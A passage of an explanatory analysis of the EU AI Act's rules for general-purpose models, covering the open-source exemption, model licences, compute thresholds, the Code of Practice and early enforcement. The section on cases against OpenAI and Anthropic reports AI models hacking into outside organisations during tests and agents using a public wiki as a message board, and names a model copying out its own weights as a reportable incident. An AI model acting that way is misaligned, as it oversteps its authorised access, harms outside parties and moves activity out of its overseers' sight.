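The third condition, in section 4.2.3, requires the weights, the architecture and information on usage to be public. The usage information must at least describe the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system. The training data and code can stay private.

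A model cannot be exempt until its weights are released, even if its licence meets every condition. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 only on its own platform on 16 July 2026 (Interconnected, *Kimi's Tightrope*) and released the weights later that month. It did the same with the successor, K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported the launch in late October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on 5 November. A provider that launches a model this way needs the full documentation on the first day and can stop maintaining it when the weights are released, perhaps a fortnight later.

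### Current licences

The standard permissive licences easily meet the Commission's licensing requirements. The MIT licence lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction", including by selling copies, and requires only that they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 adds conditions, such as marking changed files, but also grants a patent licence, which fits the Commission's requirement that the provider not use its intellectual property to restrict use. The MIT licence does not mention patents, but its grant is so broad that the Commission is unlikely to object.

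Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 does not meet the Commission's conditions for the exemption. A company must ask Meta for a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release, and the Commission rejects limits of this kind. The terms for Llama 4 also withhold the licence from people and companies based in the EU, although they may use products that others build on the model.

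A different licence would not exempt the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the systemic-risk threshold. The two smaller versions, at about 7 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, are below the threshold and could be exempt if Meta dropped the user limit and any other disqualifying terms.

Moonshot's licences have become more restrictive. For Kimi K2, it added one condition to the MIT licence: a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". K2 probably still qualifies for the exemption because the condition, although it depends on scale, requires only attribution, which the Commission allows. AboutCode's catalogue of software licences classes the text as permissive in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT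 2025*. The wording is vague, however, and in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a post to an open-source mailing list, Duan (2025) asked whether the condition applies to someone who uses Kimi only to clean the training data for another model.

The licence for K3, published with the weights on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, requires much more than attribution from some companies. Those that sell access to language models as a service, and whose group has revenue above $20 million over any twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any external commercial use of K3, unless they use it through Moonshot or a certified partner. The revenue need not come from K3 or even from AI. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and says that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it.

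This is a separate commercial licence for a specific use, so K3 fails the first condition. If Moonshot charges for the agreement, K3 also fails the second. A start-up with no revenue can do almost anything with the model, but Moonshot must still provide the full documentation.

Other Chinese developers have similar terms. MiniMax requires a separate licence above 100 million monthly users and forbids using its model or the outputs to improve any other large language model. Forkast reports that Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-max has a revenue threshold of $50 million, and sees this as a way to earn royalties from widespread adoption. Such terms suit developers who want to share their models with everyone except competing cloud companies, but models released under them do not qualify for the exemption.

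### The largest open models

Switching to an MIT licence would probably not help Moonshot. Epoch AI's list predates K3, but the model's size allows a rough estimate. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, of which 104.2 billion are active for each token, according to the blog genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If Moonshot used as many tokens as for K2, 15.5 trillion according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), pre-training took

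6 × (104.2 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is only 3% below the systemic-risk threshold, and post-training adds to it. Moonshot trained nine specialised "teacher" models and distilled them into K3. The annex's exclusion for distillation might cover the teachers' own training, but the rest of the post-training would count. K3.1 Pro must have a higher total, because Moonshot made it by post-training K3 further.

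The number of tokens is the weakest part of the estimate, so it helps to ask how many it would take for pre-training alone to reach 10^25 FLOP:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 52 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104.2 billion | 16 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4.1 trillion |

Two of the small models in the Commission's annex used 36 trillion tokens. Training K3 on that much data would take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek V4 Pro would also pass the threshold, even though it has less than half as many active parameters.

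K3 is therefore very probably above the threshold. If it is just below, the Commission could still designate it, and Moonshot would struggle to argue that its best model is not among the most advanced. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an independent index. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, the exemption will increasingly be limited to small and medium-sized models.

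### Too strict or too loose?

Some critics think the conditions are too hard on open-source developers. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open Source AI* (2024) objected to the bar on monetisation, though it was discussing the Act's separate exemption for AI other than general-purpose models. For general-purpose models, the guidelines answer part of this objection by allowing optional paid services, so open-source companies can still give away their software and sell support for it, as they usually do.

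The Open Source Initiative was concerned instead about the Code of Practice, and says in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* that the first draft contained terms open-source projects could not have met. A reply on its forum notes that the third draft made acceptable-use policies optional. A mandatory policy would have been difficult for developers because an open-source licence is supposed to permit any use.

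In *Open Source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 calls the Act's definition of open source minimalist because it doesn't guarantee access to the training data or a practical chance of reproducing the model. It also warns of "open washing", where a company calls a model open but restricts its use, and gives Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct as examples. The guidelines address the problem with Llama. Mistral 7B-Instruct is a poor example because Mistral released it under Apache 2.0. The criticism about training data is valid, but the Commission could not have addressed it without going beyond the text of the Act.

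Disclosing training data is not a condition of the exemption, though EuroProspects treats it as part of the legal definition. EuroProspects reports that 97% of Chinese open-source models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic training data. A provider that publishes no summary of its training content may still be breaking Article 53(1)(d), which applies to both open and closed models.

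A stronger argument against lightening the duties at all is that public weights don't reveal what the documentation would. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the documentation for downstream companies covers where the training data came from and how the provider curated it, and the documentation for authorities includes the training process and energy consumption. A hospital supplier that builds on an exempt model needs to know about the model's data and testing as much as one that pays for a closed model, but it has no right to that information. In return, the supplier can test the weights itself, and small developers can release models without paying for paperwork. That seems a fair trade for a university's model, but less so for one from a large company that could easily afford the documentation.

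### What developers do

The best evidence of how developers have responded comes from *Studying AI Act Mentions* by Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), who searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for explicit references to the Act. Their data cover public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. They collected more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or app), about a million discussions and over 70 million records of changes. Two people classified the matches by hand and discarded many false ones.

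Only 1,394 cards (0.033%) mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,012 described models, and 94% of those contained only a short claim of compliance or statement of who was responsible for it. Nine cards in the whole sample contained a claim that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One developer gave training compute below 10^23 FLOP as the reason, mistaking the Commission's indicative criterion for a threshold in the Act.

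Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many developers say nothing because they rely on the open-source exemption, and that many of them rely on it wrongly. The silence is weak evidence for this, since most of the three million models are probably too small or too narrow to be general-purpose, or are lightly fine-tuned versions of other developers' models. The search would also have missed any training-data summary that didn't name the Act.

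Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite earlier research that found only 37.8% of models on the platform declared a machine-readable licence. A model with no licence at all cannot be exempt, because nobody has permission to modify or redistribute it. In their own data, a third of the model repositories had no model card, where developers normally put the usage information that section 4.2.3 requires.

A few developers have reacted more strongly. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, said it was withdrawing them, partly to prepare for the Act. Users have also begun to accuse others of breaking the Act. They did so in 15 discussions, but one person started ten of those, and several commenters reported that person for spam. Four of the other five were about licences and copyright, including a complaint about a repository with no licence file.

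## What does signing the Code of Practice change?

Even an exempt open-source provider needs a copyright policy, and most other providers also need documentation. The European Commission explains in its guidelines who has these duties, but not what an adequate policy or set of documents contains. Providers can find that guidance in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have since confirmed that the code is adequate for showing compliance.

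The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* provides the Code's three chapters. The Transparency chapter covers documentation and comes with a form for providers to fill in. The Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. Both are open to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter covers the extra duties in Article 55, so it matters only to providers of models with systemic risk.

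A provider that follows the whole Code may still have to:

- notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk (Article 52);
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere (Article 54);
- publish a summary of the training content (Article 53(1)(d)).

None of the Code's three chapters deals with the summary of training content that Article 53(1) requires, although section 5.1 of the guidelines says that providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 53(1). The Commission has issued a separate template for the summary, which all providers must use.

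### With and without a signature

The main benefit of signing is more predictable supervision. For providers that adhere to the Code, the Commission will focus on checking whether they keep their commitments. It also promises them "increased trust" for being open about their measures, though it attaches no specific advantage to this. If a signatory breaks the rules, the Commission may reduce the fine in view of the commitments the signatory has implemented, so a company that signs the Code and then ignores it should expect no reduction.

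Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently, so they can influence how the AI Office interprets it. During the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, according to the European Commission's FAQ.

Signing may also commit a provider to more than the Act requires, on one Commission spokesman's reading. In April 2026, when Anthropic had not yet made its cybersecurity models available in the EU, spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out that the company had committed to the Code. He said this included an obligation to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The Act's own duties depend on placing a model on the EU market.

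A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that providers that do not sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's lifecycle.

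Providers can sign some chapters and not others, but they lose the benefits for any chapter they leave out. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act, providers may use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards give them a presumption of conformity. Some explainers overstate what a signature does. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, for instance, describes non-signatories as lacking "a presumption of compliance", which wrongly implies that signatories have one.

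European standards bodies develop harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes them in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider meets one, the Commission must presume that the provider fulfils the duties the standard covers. Signatories of the Code don't get this presumption. The AI Office and the AI Board have judged the Code adequate but haven't assessed what each company does under it.

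A signatory could run every evaluation that the Safety and Security chapter calls for and still miss a dangerous ability in its model. The Commission could then argue that Article 55 required more. The signatory would have good evidence in its favour, and would probably face a smaller fine if it lost, but it would still have to argue that it had complied. If it had followed a harmonised standard instead, the Commission would first have to overcome the presumption of conformity.

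The Commission describes the Code as a temporary tool until harmonised standards are ready. If the standards come too late or are unsatisfactory, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications.

### Which chapters matter to whom

Which parts of the Code are useful depends on how the guidelines classify the provider.

| Provider | Relevant chapters | Duties outside the Code |
|---|---|---|
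| Frontier developer | All three | Notification, training summary, representative |
| Small developer just above 10^23 FLOP | Transparency, Copyright | Training summary, representative |
| Modifier of an ordinary model, past the one-third line | Transparency and Copyright, for the modification only | Summary of the new data, representative |
| Modifier of a model with systemic risk, past the one-third line | All three | Notification, training summary, representative |
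| Exempt open-source provider | Copyright | Training summary |

The representative is necessary only for providers based outside the EU.

The Safety and Security chapter is the most important one for a frontier developer because it turns the broadly worded Article 55 into specific practices. Moonshot AI, whose open-weight Kimi K3 was very probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, would need to follow all three chapters or use an alternative to each.

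The small developer might have trained a model like Model C in the Commission's annex, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. With an error of 30%, the most the Commission tolerates, the true figure could be as low as 9.1 × 10^22, below the threshold. The developer could spend money on a better estimate or on arguing that the model is too narrow to be general-purpose. Following two chapters of the Code may well be cheaper, although signing them would not settle whether the model is general-purpose. Under Article 56(7), the developer may also sign the Safety and Security chapter, but it has no legal need to.

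A modifier that becomes a provider appears to need to sign the Code itself, because the original provider's commitments concern the original provider's duties. If the original model doesn't carry systemic risk, the modifier just has to document its changes and the new data. If it does, the modifier has to apply the Safety and Security chapter to a model that someone else trained. Cursor may be in a similar position with Composer, which it built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and probably trained past 10^25 FLOP. Neither company was on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, so Cursor may have to explain its own safety measures without relying on the Code or on Moonshot's compliance with it.

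An exempt open-source provider does not need the Transparency chapter unless it loses the exemption, for example by adopting a more restrictive licence for its next model. Such a provider could presumably sign the Copyright chapter alone, since the Commission accepted xAI's signature of a single chapter.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the full Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral AI from Europe. Mistral signed even though it had joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the Act by two years, a request the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

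In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories of the Code of Practice. Eight little-known ones, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, are no longer on the list, and one, AI Studio Delta, has been added. The Commission gives no reason for the changes on the list's web page. No large developer has left.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax are not on the list, and neither is Meta, which has publicly refused to sign. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on 18 July 2025 that the Code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Iyer, 2025, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI code of practice*). According to AI News, Kaplan added that this over-reach would hold back frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that want to build on them.

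MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports the Commission's position that the Code is voluntary but will be the benchmark for showing compliance. This does not answer the complaint that the Code goes further than the Act. The guidelines, whose content the Commission approved on the day of Kaplan's post, let Meta comply in its own way if it can explain how (section 5.1).

Meta did sign a different EU code a year later. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* describes that code, which covers marking and detecting AI-generated content under Article 50.

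### From duties to enforcement

Providers have had to comply with the duties in Chapter V since 2 August 2025. Companies that were already training a model with systemic risk, or planning to, had two weeks from that date to notify the Commission. For the next year, the Commission could designate models as carrying systemic risk, but it could not fine anyone.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92) and order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). Under Article 101 it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €300 million. Smaller companies can be fined up to €15 million, which is 7.5 times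 the annual turnover of a company with a turnover of €2 million.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In section 5.3, the Commission says they need not retrain a model, or make it unlearn data, if that is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be disproportionately hard. They must disclose and justify such cases in the copyright policy and the training summary.

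In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that even before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments and the Commission can make them binding.

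### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

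One set of questions was about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, listed the topics in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*:

- how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models;
- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outside;
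- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The other set covered copyright and transparency, including the training summaries, which many companies had filled in with little detail or not published.

The lawyer Mätzler, who has represented GPAI providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office evidently expected providers to have already checked the thresholds, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55.

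A company that ignores such a request will get a second one and can be fined if it still does not reply, according to Euractiv. It can also be fined for incomplete or misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

It is hard to tell whether the AI Office treated non-signatories differently. Virkkunen said the office had not sent requests to some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, and had contacted companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention signatures. At least nine of the recipients were not on the September list of signatories, because that list has only 22 names, including xAI. The true number is probably higher, because signatories have more occasions to talk to the AI Office and so were more likely to be left out. Non-signatories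 may therefore have received more requests even if the AI Office did not select them for refusing to sign.

The AI Office has limited capacity to follow up on the answers. In a parliamentary reply before enforcement began, Virkkunen said it had more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also provides support. According to Cornelißen, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September. The AI Office has also appointed a scientific adviser, Professor Abate, whom the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes as a specialist in verifying and controlling AI systems. The office has opened channels for complaints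 and whistleblowers, which could be an easy way to find problems that providers do not report.

### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the full Code, and as far as is publicly known, both are closer to formal proceedings than any company that refused to sign. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into Hugging Face during security testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during tests.

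On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had submitted its report on another incident, in which its agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about this one for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

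By mid-October the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office did so after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

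The Commission would likely face a difficulty because the events happened during testing, while the Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market. The guidelines help the Commission here because they treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run. Section 5.2 also counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights, as incidents to report. But if a company never intended to offer the tested model in the EU, the Commission's case would be weaker, and it might have to rely on what the company promised by signing the Code.

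The AI Office had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 5 December 2026. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that it could do so that month or in January. Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model, but no case against Meta has been reported. This shows that signing offers little protection when something goes badly wrong, though not that Meta is better off for refusing to sign, since the incidents may have differed in seriousness.

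### Pressure to sign

Critics can fairly object that companies can't refuse to sign the Code without consequences, which makes Meta's complaint that the Code exceeds the Act matter more. A company that refuses may face more questions, has to justify its own methods and has no commitments under the Code to count in its favour if the Commission fines it. According to Mätzler, the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way", whereas the Act only requires them to comply with the Act itself. If the AI Office really measures all providers against the Code, a company avoids very little by refusing to sign.

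The Commission justifies the extra scrutiny by saying that it knows less about how non-signatories comply and so needs more detail from them. This is a good reason to ask more questions at the start, but it no longer applies once a company has told the AI Office as much as a signatory would have. Any heavier scrutiny after that would amount to a penalty for not signing.

The Commission's reason also doesn't justify treating every gap between a company's measures and the Code as a failing. If Meta is right that some of the Code's measures go beyond the Act, it should be able to leave them out and say why. The guidelines don't rule this out, because they offer the gap analysis only as an example. The Commission could remove most of the doubt by stating that "the Act does not require this" is an acceptable explanation for a gap.

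So far, the Code looks less compulsory for large companies than the guidelines suggested it would be. Meta and the big Chinese developers have not signed it, with no publicly known penalty, and they can afford lawyers to design and defend an alternative. A small company has much less choice, because it faces the same €15 million maximum fine and filling in the Code's form costs far less than inventing its own method and persuading the AI Office to accept it.
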